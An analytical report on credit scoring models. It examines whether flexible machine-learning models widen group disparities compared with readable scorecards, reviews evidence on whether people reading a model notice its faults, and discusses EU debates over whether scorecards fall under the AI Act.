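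A more expensive loan is harder to repay. On a five-year car loan of 15,000 dollars, the monthly payment is about 290 dollars at 6% interest and 334 at 12%. If the extra 44 dollars causes a late payment, the borrower's next score falls, which may lead to another expensive loan. Re-estimating the weights would not reveal this effect, because the loan terms affect both the inputs and the outcome. Measuring it would require comparing similar borrowers who received different terms, ideally assigned at random. The Federal Reserve had no data on wealth, employment or education, so it could not even compare people of equal wealth.

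## Whether flexible models produce larger or smaller disparities

The population studies mostly tested scorecards on their own. To learn whether a flexible model would widen or narrow the gaps between groups, researchers have to fit both kinds of model to the same loans. In the several studies that did this, the flexible model more often had the larger disparity, but some of the differences were tiny, and others depended on the cut-off, the measure or the settings used to fit the model.

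### Who gains from a better fit

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares predictions of default on US mortgages from logistic regression and from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest gave about 65% of white and Asian borrowers a lower predicted risk than the regression did, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to a question-and-answer page about the research, also titled *Predictably unequal?*. In a simple model of the lending market, using the forest also increased differences in interest rates, both between and within groups.

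Fuster and colleagues consider two explanations. The forest may fit relationships that the regression misses, which they call flexibility, or it may infer a borrower's race from the permitted inputs, which they call triangulation.

A flexible model can create a disparity even when race has no effect on default. Suppose the default risk of 900 borrowers depends only on their debt, in the same way for both racial groups. A straight line fitted to all the borrowers slightly misestimates the risk at each level of debt.

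| Debt | Actual default rate | Prediction from a straight line | Group A borrowers | Group B borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 1% | 160 | 140 |
| Medium | 4% | 6% | 280 | 20 |
| High | 12% | 11% | 160 | 140 |

The line predicts an average default rate of 6% for both groups. A model that follows the curve predicts the actual rates, which average 5.6% in group A and 6.8% in group B. Group A's predicted rate falls because nearly half its borrowers have medium debt, where the line overestimates the risk of default.

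A scorecard with a band for each level of debt would fit this curve just as well. Bands therefore already give scorecard builders some of what a flexible model adds to a straight-line regression.

As an extreme case of triangulation, suppose group B consists of city people with cars and country people without them, while group A consists of city people without cars and country people with them. The groups are the same size, half of each lives in a city, and 15% of group B default against 5% of group A. Car owners and non-owners both default at 10%, as do city and country people, so a scorecard would give no points for either fact and predict 10% for everyone. A random forest could combine the two facts to identify the group exactly, and predict 15% for group B and 5% for group A.

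A column for VoxEU describes how the researchers separated the two effects. They first added race to a logistic regression on the permitted inputs, to measure the effect of including race in a simple model. They then kept race in and replaced the regression with a random forest, to measure the additional effect of flexibility. On the mortgage data, flexibility accounted for most of the change.

The method would correctly attribute all of the improvement in the car example to race. In the debt example, it would attribute 16% of the improvement in squared error to race, although race has no effect there, because a group term partly corrects the line's errors. The method can also understate the role of race. If income predicts default more strongly in one group, a regression with a simple race term misses the difference, and the method attributes the forest's improvement to flexibility even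 if the forest could achieve it only by reconstructing race. The split is therefore approximate. If flexibility does dominate, removing proxies from a random forest would leave most of the wider gap in place.

### A fairness test for any model

Fuster and colleagues compared predicted risks and interest rates. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, compared yes-or-no decisions, using a test that works on any model. For approval rates, the test counts the approved and refused applicants in each group and compares these four counts with the numbers expected if approval were unrelated to group:

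$$F = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

If *F* is above 3.84, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and the model fails. The test for error rates applies the same calculation separately to people who repaid and people who defaulted, then adds the results and uses a higher threshold.

The file of 1,000 German loans includes 310 women, of whom 109 defaulted, and 690 men, of whom 191 defaulted. Suppose a model refused exactly the 300 people who defaulted. If it had refused women and men at the same rate, it would have refused 93 women instead of 109, so *F* is 5.7 and the model fails the approval test. It would still pass the test of error rates, because it made no mistakes.

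Hurlin and colleagues fitted six kinds of model to this file with gender left out. Most passed, but the neural network failed, with a p-value of about 0.01. They fitted and tested the models on the same loans, so a network that had partly memorised who defaulted would also have reproduced part of the file's gap between men and women.

Their results for 25,983 Taiwanese credit card clients are more convincing, because they tested the models on a third of the clients, who were not used to fit them. Logistic regression passed the fairness tests. The neural network and XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, failed the test on approval rates. XGBoost also failed a test of whether men and women who would repay had the same chance of approval.

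These failures may reflect very small gaps. If 60% of the tested clients were women, as in the full file, and the model approved 80% of clients, XGBoost's p-value of 0.022 would correspond to a gap in approval rates of about 2 percentage points and an adverse impact ratio above 0.97. In the smaller German file, women's approval rate could be 5 points lower than men's and the model would still pass. A pass for the regression and a fail for the network therefore do not show how much their disparities differ.

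A readable model also failed on the German data. Hurlin and colleagues changed the range of settings searched when fitting a decision tree, for example by limiting the tree to nine levels instead of 29. The first tree had passed, but the second failed almost every fairness test, although both followed ordinary industry practice. In a larger experiment, they tried 891 combinations of settings and found 33 trees that predicted reasonably well but failed on approval rates. A test at the 5% level would fail about 5% of fair models by chance, though trees fitted to the same loans are not independent trials. It is more certain that small choices in fitting can change the test results, even when anyone can read the finished tree.

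### Finding the inputs responsible

A random forest or neural network has no rows of points that an overseer could use to work out what each input adds to a gap. Hurlin and colleagues instead give every applicant the same value for one input, run the model again and recalculate *F*. They repeat this for each possible value and show the results in a graph they call a fairness partial dependence plot. If any value brings *F* below the threshold, the input is a candidate for causing the failure.

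This works on the car example. If the analyst records everyone as a car owner, the forest's predictions vary only with where people live. Half of each group lives in a city, so the gap disappears. The plot would identify car ownership even though owning a car is uncorrelated with both group membership and default.

Something similar may have happened in the German tree that failed. Six inputs were candidates, including whether the applicant had a telephone, which was only weakly related to gender and default. When Hurlin and colleagues recorded everyone as having no telephone, the p-value rose from 0.02 to 0.52, while the tree's AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. Dropping an input and refitting worked less well. Without credit history, the new tree still failed on approval rates, and without account status, its AUC fell to 0.673.

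Each adjusted tree is a possible less discriminatory alternative, but a tree can pass the test and still be a poor one. When account status was set to one particular value, the tree approved everybody, which equalizes approval rates but is useless to a lender. On average, the adjustments raised the cost of wrong decisions by 11.5% to 14.5%, depending on how heavily a default was weighted against refusing a good customer. But setting the purpose of every loan to one particular value reduced the cost by 8.7% when a default counted twice as much as such a refusal.

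### Twenty thousand applications in Southern Europe

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) reports a much larger disparity, comparing models on applications to a digital lender. In its data, 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Membership in the disadvantaged group is estimated from surnames and ZIP codes.

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
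|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression, reweighted | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Gradient boosting, debiased | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Reweighting makes some past loans count for more during fitting, so that default is no longer associated with the group. To debias the boosted trees, the study added a second model that predicted applicants' group from the trees' outputs, and penalized the trees whenever that prediction was correct. On these figures, the neural network has a wider gap than the regression, but correcting the regression changes its ratio twice as much as replacing it with the network.

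However, the study's figures are inconsistent. The regression's Brier score, which is the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, is 0.162. Predicting the 15.2% default rate for everyone would give a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.129. The reported approval gap of 5.7 percentage points and ratio of 0.67 can both be true only if the lender approves about 12% of one group and 17% of the other. With so few approvals and defaults, at most a third of the decisions could be correct, yet the reported accuracy is 78.5%. The study also states that no group features went into the model, but its list of coefficients includes one for the group. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the comparison adds little to the evidence from mortgages and Taiwan.

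### How much weight a model gives to race

Some comparisons measure the importance of race inside the model instead of the gap in its results. In *Shapley values and fairness*, Giudici and Neelakantan used 157,269 mortgage applications made in New York in 2017 to build models that predicted whether the lender refused the loan, with race as an input. An input's Shapley value is the average change in a prediction from adding that input to each possible combination of the others. Giudici and Neelakantan expressed each input's values as a share of the total.

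| Loans | Race's share in logistic regression | Race's share in random forest |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34% (1st of 7 inputs) | 3% (7th of 7) |
| Above the median amount | 43% (1st of 6) | 91% (1st of 6) |
| Below the median amount | 13% (2nd of 6) | 1% (5th of 6) |

Giudici and Neelakantan conclude that both models are unfair. The regression depends heavily on race across all loans, while the forest appears fair until they separate the large loans from the small ones. They call this Simpson's paradox, in which combining subgroups hides or reverses a pattern within them. An overseer who looked only at the first row would wrongly prefer the forest.

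The shares reveal little about the size of the disparity, though. The correlations in the study imply that lenders refused roughly 6% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants, which makes the adverse impact ratio about 0.96. A share also depends on how much the other inputs matter, so a 91% share could still be a small amount. The forest's shares also seem unstable, since gender, which had almost no correlation with refusal, accounts for 25% of the total across all loans but only 0.3% for small loans and 2% for large ones.

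Neither model included the applicants' credit scores or existing debts, so the effect attributed to race may reflect differences in credit history that the lenders could see. The study is useful as a warning against pooling all loans, but it does not establish that either kind of model treats Black applicants worse than the other does.

### How the cut-off and the target change the answer

The debt example shows how two sound comparisons of the same models can disagree. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted default rate is above 5%. With the straight line, it approves only people with low debt, who make up 27% of group A and 47% of group B. With the curve, it also approves people with medium debt, and the approval rates rise to 73% and 53%. The adverse impact ratio falls from 1.75 to 0.73. At a limit of 8%, both models approve the same people, so the ratio is 0.73 for both. A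 comparison of interest rates would show a difference between the models at any limit, because their predictions differ.

The size of the disparity also depends on the fairness measure. A model that predicts the German file better will tend to refuse more of the people who default, and women in the file defaulted more often than men. Greater accuracy can therefore make the model more likely to fail a test that compares approval rates and more likely to pass one that compares error rates.

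Studies also differ in what their models are trained to predict. A model trained on repayment can correct a loan officer's mistaken refusals if the data include enough similar people who received loans. When a model is trained on refusals, like those in the New York study, the same mistakes count as correct answers, and a flexible model may reproduce them more closely. For example, if officers were strict with Black applicants only on large loans, a regression without a term for that combination would spread the effect over all loans, while a random forest could reproduce it on large loans alone.

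### What neural networks add

A neural network can learn interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another, without anyone specifying them. *Fairness by Design*, a summary of research on credit models, gives the example of income affecting default risk differently across age groups or occupations. An ordinary scorecard gives a farmer and a nurse with the same income the same points for it, unless its builder adds a row for the combination of income and occupation.

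To measure how much of a model lies outside its readable coefficients, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, built a hybrid. Its log-odds of default are the sum of a logistic regression's linear formula and the output of a neural network:

$$\ln(\text{odds of default}) = \underbrace{b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j}_{\text{readable part}} + \underbrace{d(x)}_{\text{neural part}}$$

Without a further restriction, the network could absorb some of the linear effects and make the coefficients meaningless. The method prevents this by subtracting from the network's internal outputs everything a linear formula could predict from the inputs. The same kind of subtraction gives a regression coefficient its meaning when inputs overlap. The variation in scores then divides exactly into a share from the readable linear formula and a share from the network.

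They fitted the hybrid, a logistic regression and a neural network to eight public credit files. Four of the files show the range of results. The last column gives the share of people for whom the full score moves opposite to the direction implied by the most misleading coefficient.

| File | AUC, regression | AUC, network | AUC, hybrid | Score variation from readable part | Decisions changed by neural part | Coefficient has wrong direction, worst input |
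|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 40% | 3.4% | 22% |
| Taiwan | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 53% | 8.4% | 47% |
| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 75% | 0.0% | 43% |
| South German | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 96% | 3.0% | 16% |

The hybrid's coefficients are readable, but they describe only part of the model. In the Taiwanese file, someone who read only the coefficients would get the decision wrong for about one client in twelve. For one input, a change that should raise the predicted risk, judging by the coefficient, lowers it for nearly half of the clients.

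The column on decisions probably makes the readable part look more complete than it is. Medina-Olivares and colleagues count a decision as changed only if the predicted default rate crosses 50%. In the UK file, only 4% of people defaulted, so both versions would accept nearly everyone. A real lender would set the cutoff well below 50%, where the two versions might disagree more often.

In six of the eight files, the neural network's AUC was either less than two points above the regression's or, in two cases, slightly below it. The large gain in Give Me Some Credit may overstate what a lender would get by replacing a scorecard, because the regression fitted a straight line to each continuous input instead of dividing it into bands, as scorecards usually do.

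Medina-Olivares and colleagues then tried to reduce disparities between people aged 25 or under and everyone else. They added a penalty for differences between the two groups' predicted risks, measured separately among people who defaulted and people who repaid. No kind of model did best on every file. The neural network and the hybrid generally gave better combinations of accuracy and equality on the two files where they had already predicted much better. On the South German file, the regression reached a small gap more directly.

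A model could also achieve equality by losing all predictive value. On a file of 233,154 vehicle loans, a light penalty reduced the network's AUC to 0.500, no better than guessing, while the regression's was 0.595 and the hybrid's 0.611. A model that gives everyone the same score has no group disparity, but it cannot distinguish good payers from bad ones. In the Taiwanese file, the hybrid's AUC was 0.774 under the same penalty and 0.665 under one ten times as strong.

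The penalty can make the readable part of the model less reliable. When Medina-Olivares and colleagues increased the penalty from zero to one in a simulation with curves and interactions, the share of people for whom the worst input's coefficient had the wrong direction rose from 4% to 42%. An overseer who checked only the coefficients would therefore understand the fairer model less well than the original.

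Neural networks can also use text, images and detailed transaction histories, which scorecards cannot use directly. These data can narrow a gap in approval rates. In the earlier example of thin files, a lender that required a 90% chance of repayment refused everyone without a credit record, and the adverse impact ratio was 0.56. Suppose bank transactions divided those people into equal halves with repayment rates of 95% and 65%. Approving the half with the 95% rate would add 50 people from group A and 250 from group B and raise the ratio to 0.85. A scorecard could achieve the same ratio if someone added a row summarizing the transactions, such as months of rent paid on time.

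The same transactions might include money sent to relatives abroad or donations to a mosque. A reader would easily notice a scorecard row for either, but a network could use them without any row or label to check.

To explain such a model, analysts usually fit or calculate a simpler description afterwards. Medina-Olivares and colleagues point out that this description is not the rule itself, so it can be informative overall but wrong about an individual decision. For example, a standard partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input is set to different values for everyone. In the car example, the average is 10% whether everyone owns a car or nobody does, and whether everyone lives in a city or in the country. Both plots would be flat, so a reader would conclude that neither input mattered, although together they determine every applicant's score.

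## Whether people who can read a model notice its faults

The flat plots in the car example show how a simplified description of a model can mislead its reader. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using readable models, which avoid this problem because they need no separate description. Her argument is strongest for the kind of data lenders hold. But a readable model helps an overseer only if people who can read it notice its faults, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

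### The case for readable models

Rudin points out that if an after-the-fact explanation matched the original model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about one decision in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether hers is one of them.

Even an explanation that predicts a model's output well can give the wrong reasons for it. COMPAS is a proprietary formula that American courts use to estimate who will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, found that race mattered, and said COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, race could matter in the approximation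 without being an input to COMPAS. The 9.2-point figure from the North Carolina study of VantageScores has the same weakness.

Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models predict better on data whose inputs already have a clear meaning, such as payment records. Many people accept the problems with opaque models because they expect better predictions in return. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and then correcting the data improved it much more. She also argues on theoretical grounds that if the data allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is probably readable. But those models may include several readable ones that give the same coefficient different signs, as the spring and autumn scorecards did, so finding an accurate readable model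 does not settle what its rows mean.

Readable models are also easier to combine with other information. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If they could read the formula, they could see that they had to consider the seriousness of the charge themselves. Short models also leave less room for data entry mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts, and if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73% of forms contain an error. With three facts, as in the first scorecard in this report, the figure is 3%. An opaque model with three inputs would have the same error rate, but a readable one also lets the applicant recalculate her score after finding a mistake.

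Rudin suggests that the law could forbid opaque models in some high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, agree that after-the-fact explanations are of little use to policymakers, but warn that a readable model is sometimes less accurate. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model, though she accepts that building a good readable one can take much more work.

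### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO gave researchers about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 inputs for each, and asked them to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the instructions were to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards. She and her colleagues entered a readable one instead and won a FICO award.

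*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which consists of ten small scorecards. One covers late payments, for example, and another covers how long accounts have been open. Each produces a probability of default, and the model combines the ten in a weighted sum. For many inputs, a worse value can never lower the predicted risk, because each step towards a worse value adds an amount that cannot be negative. For example, an "external risk estimate" below 81 adds 0.768 to the risk score on its small scorecard, one below 76 adds another 0.595, and so on.

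The researchers compared the model with others on the same data, using the inputs both in their original form and divided into bands.

| Model | AUC, original inputs | AUC, banded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten small scorecards | | 0.806 |
| One large scorecard | | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Best of six neural networks | 0.764 | 0.800 |

Banding improved the regression by three points and the neural networks by more, and every model in the table then performed about equally well. The small differences in the last column could easily be chance. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an earlier paper on the entry, attributes the similar performance to the data, since each of the 23 inputs already means something by itself. The file contains unusually risky borrowers, about half of whom fell behind,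 so the result may not carry over to every lender. It is still good evidence that a lender with ordinary credit data can often have a readable model with little or no loss of accuracy.

However, the winning model is not fully readable, because the external risk estimate is itself a summary of other risk markers. A reader of the model can see exactly how many points the estimate contributes, but not how it was calculated.

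### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known fault found by reading a model comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. That gap is much wider than the one in the FICO data.

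Another method in the project produced written rules, and one of them predicted a lower risk of dying for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

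The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have corrected that pattern, but had no way of knowing what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve, to the records of 14,199 of these patients. With ten pairs of interacting inputs added, the model predicted slightly better than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.846. It again gave asthma patients a lower risk, and did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients too had received earlier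 or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve also led them to notice that nobody in the file had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the records gave every normal rate as zero.

This is strong evidence that reading a model can expose faults that an accuracy score would hide. But researchers on the 1990s project also had readable models, and they did not recognise the problems with lung disease and chest pain. All three patterns at least ran in a direction that might surprise a doctor. A smaller distortion can change the size of an effect but leave its direction plausible. In the earlier example of the loan officer who asked about jobs, the scorecard deducted 7 points for a missed payment when the right figure was about 51. Any reader would expect a deduction, so the row would look fine.

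Readers also could not explain the asthma rule from the model alone. They had to know how hospitals treated these patients. Whether the rule was a fault depended on how the model was used. In slides for the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the pneumonia model as correct for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare with the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know how they would fare without it.

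### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Caruana and colleagues were experts examining a model term by term, but many people who work with models see one case at a time and have to make a decision about it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied that situation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 Americans recruited online.

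Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. Some saw its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed.

As expected, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model did, although most would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

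The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. In the first experiment, people who could see this figure on the screen corrected the price less than those who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people who saw the formula correct the error less? |
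|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People wrote down their own price before meeting the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The formula may have distracted people from the apartment. The warning in the fourth experiment drew their attention back to it, and in the third they had already thought about the apartment by themselves. Another possible reason is that people in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who saw the formula guessed well, and may then have stuck to a number that was too high. Distraction is the better explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing and the effect still appeared in the group without a warning.

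Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they chose the odd apartments for that reason. People who were looking for a fault could therefore find it in the formula. A lender's model reviewer is in much the same position as the researchers, while an underwriter working through applications is closer to the participants. The comparison is loose, since the participants were not professionals and an underwriter might learn a scorecard's weak points over time. But it suggests that printing the points beside each application is a poor substitute for a separate review.

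### A women's college in a loan application

A proxy is harder to notice than an extra bathroom, because the reader has to know what the input stands for. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asking 350 people to judge whether applicants would repay small loans on time.

The loans came from Prosper, an American lending website, but the researchers invented each borrower's gender and made women more likely to have paid late. They then fitted logistic regressions that were biased against women. One version used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. In both versions, each participant first saw five women and five men, and the model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would pay on time. Some participants also saw a chart of how much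 each displayed input had raised or lowered the prediction.

When the chart included gender, people who saw it were more likely to call the model unfair than people without a chart. When it included university instead, the chart did not change how fair people thought the model was. In both versions, people with the chart approved fewer women than people without it, even in the gender version, where more of them noticed the bias.

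Participants' comments suggest why the bias was so hard to notice in the college version. One person with a chart wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The chart's bar for university looked like an ordinary judgement of a school's quality, and people adopted that judgement. Another participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but couldn't tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased.

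Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. They also told some participants in the university version which colleges were linked to women. Learning both facts made people more likely to call the model unfair, whether or not they had a chart, but only those with a chart changed their decisions and approved more women.

People who had the chart and all the information about groups did not treat women and men more equally than people who had neither. The information seems mainly to have undone the harm from the chart. Some participants trusted the model whatever they learned, including one who wrote that if it was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

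The participants were amateurs, and at first nobody asked them to look for unfairness. They saw a chart for each applicant and only some of the inputs, so the study did not test how people read a complete scorecard. But a women's college is about as obvious as a proxy for gender can be, and an input such as the age of someone's oldest account would give a reader much less reason to suspect a proxy.

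### Showing borrowers the exact rule

Borrowers read models for another reason, to decide whether to challenge a refusal. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. In the experiment, 8,860 adults imagined they were applicants and judged five credit decisions made by a simple decision tree. Some participants saw a list of all the data available to the tree, with averages for past applicants. Others saw the inputs it had used, with their importance and similar background information, and a further group saw the same plus the exact rule. The table, except for its last row, gives the percentage of each group who judged a decision correctly.

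| Decision | List of all data | Inputs used and their importance | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on a wrong fact about the applicant | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal that relied on one input alone | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant input | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 76% | 76% |

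Nearly everyone noticed the factual error, a debt collection account the applicant had never had, which they could find just by comparing two entries. The next two errors were in the rule. In one, the tree refused an applicant who earned £180,000 a year and was using 11% of her available credit, because it used only debt collection accounts. In the other, it ignored an income of £280,000. People who saw the exact rule accepted these refusals more often than people who saw the same information without it. Yet they felt no less confident than that group, and more confident than people who saw only the list of data.

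Belton and colleagues suggest that the rule gave participants something to check. Participants may have confirmed that the tree had followed its rule without asking whether the rule made sense. The experiment could not test this explanation directly. The last two errors are also somewhat doubtful, because the researchers counted a refusal as wrong if it disagreed with their prediction of missed payments. Participants had no repayment data to base such a prediction on, so they had to rely on a feeling that someone with a high income ought to get credit.

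### When a rule makes sense but is wrong

Selbst and Barocas (2018) had already questioned that reliance on intuition in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can grasp how it works, and nonintuitive if people can see its rules but can't understand why the rules are what they are. A scorecard isn't inscrutable, but it can still be nonintuitive.

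Once people know what a rule is, they usually judge whether it is justified by asking if it makes sense to them. Selbst and Barocas object that machine learning is often valuable because it finds relationships that nobody expected, so a rule can seem senseless and still be statistically right. Szepannek and Lübke dropped the property input from their German scorecard because they saw no business reason for owners to default more often. They may have removed a quirk of an old dataset or a real sign of risk, such as heavy mortgage debt, and the scorecard's property row could not show which.

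Intuition can also fail in the other direction, by missing a fault. In the earlier example, a third of the coefficient for a recent move came from group membership. People who read that row have no reason to investigate it, because deducting points for a recent move seems reasonable. Goyal and colleagues' participants similarly saw nothing strange in a penalty for a supposedly weak college.

Intuition did help the pneumonia researchers, who found the asthma rule odd and then discovered what caused it. It helps when readers treat their surprise as a reason to look for evidence, but it doesn't help them with rules that don't surprise them.

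Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to explain both the model and how they built it. For a scorecard, the explanation could include the rows they dropped, the bands they merged and the coefficient signs they imposed. A reader of the spring scorecard could then see that card history had a negative coefficient before a sign constraint set it to zero, and ask why.

The evidence supports a fairly specific division between faults that a careful reader can catch and faults that remain hidden without other information.

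| Fault | What a reader needs besides the points |
|---|---|
| Points for a forbidden input, such as sex | Knowledge of the law |
| A total that someone added up wrongly | The applicant's answers |
| A wrong fact about the applicant | The true fact, which the applicant often knows |
| Points with an implausible sign | Experience of lending to notice it, and evidence about its cause to know whether it is an error |
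| Points with the right sign but the wrong size | Repayment by people like those the lender used to refuse |
| A plausible input that acts as a proxy | Group membership and repayment for the same people |

The first three are easy to check, and even people with no training did well on the third. Implausible signs are less useful to outsiders than the asthma example suggests, because scorecard builders usually remove them before anyone else sees the table, so the remaining faults will mostly be in rows that look right.

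## Whether simple models should get less oversight

If most faults in a scorecard are in rows that look right, relaxing oversight of readable models could leave those faults undetected. European and American officials have both had to decide how much a model's form should affect its oversight. In the European Union, the dispute is over whether a scorecard counts as AI, while American bank supervisors weigh a model's complexity against how much depends on it.

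### Is a scorecard AI?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as "high-risk", so companies that build it must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. While the Act was still a proposal, the European Central Bank (2021), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, noted that these requirements would apply even to a standard scorecard fitted by logistic regression. It suggested exempting regression models and decision trees used on their own under human supervision, provided they had only a minor impact on the assessment of a person's creditworthiness, a condition that a scorecard whose total decides the loan would fail.

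The banking industry asked for more. EBF's *Understanding Credit Scoring*, a 2024 statement by the European Banking Federation and six other trade associations, says the central bank stated that such models "are not risky", but leaves out the condition. The associations argued that traditional scoring is transparent, follows fixed rules and works within parameters that programmers set. A draft recital from the European Parliament had warned that simpler techniques might also leave legal gaps. The associations wanted to limit that warning to cases where lenders combined those techniques with machine learning.

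A finished scorecard doesn't change itself, but its points come from a regression on past loans, not from programmers.

The European Commission had to settle the matter in guidelines on what counts as AI. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression in credit scoring had delayed the guidelines. The argument continued after the final text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025), was published. Paragraph 42 excludes from the definition systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods".

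This could mean that regression itself is outside the Act. The Commission's explanation partly supports that reading, since it treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and lenders have used scorecards for decades. Alternatively, the paragraph may exclude only tools that make calculations faster. Fitting a regression is an optimisation problem, because software searches for the coefficients that best match the old loans. A program that speeds up this search would then be outside the Act, but the resulting scorecard might not be. The Commission's examples fit this narrower reading better, as they involve weather simulations and satellite bandwidth rather than decisions about people.

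Other paragraphs also suggest that scorecards are included. The Commission defines basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, whereas a lender fits a scorecard by learning from data. It describes supervised learning as learning from examples with known answers, and a file of loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted" fits that description. The Commission's example is a spam filter, which engineers can also build with logistic regression.

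The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, commented on the February 2025 version of the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It concluded that logistic regression falls within the Act when people use it to make decisions about other people. It also argued that how long a technique has been in use should be irrelevant. This is a good objection because long use shows that lenders are familiar with scorecards but is little evidence of how groups fare under them.

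Paragraph 49 adds another exclusion, for systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The examples are very simple, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The equivalent for the file of 1,000 loans would be to predict a 20% default rate for everyone, and a scorecard clearly does better. If logistic regression did count as a basic rule, the exclusion would cover much more than its supporters intend. On the FICO file, logistic regression with banded inputs matched the best neural network, so a basic rule could also achieve the network's performance, and the Act would not cover the network even though it is opaque.

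The exclusion might also favour the crudest models. The Finnish scoring service that gave men and Finnish speakers fewer points apparently used the rate of bad credit records in each group, which is close to predicting from an average. A lender could more easily argue that such a system counts as a "simple prediction system" than that a properly fitted regression does. Yet a tribunal found that the Finnish system discriminated directly.

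### What is still unsettled for European lenders

In March, the European Central Bank (2026) asked lawmakers to exclude generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, from the high-risk class when lenders use them alone for credit scoring. It left out the 2021 conditions about human supervision and minor impact. It named paragraph 42 as one place for the clarification, which suggests it did not think the existing wording had settled the matter.

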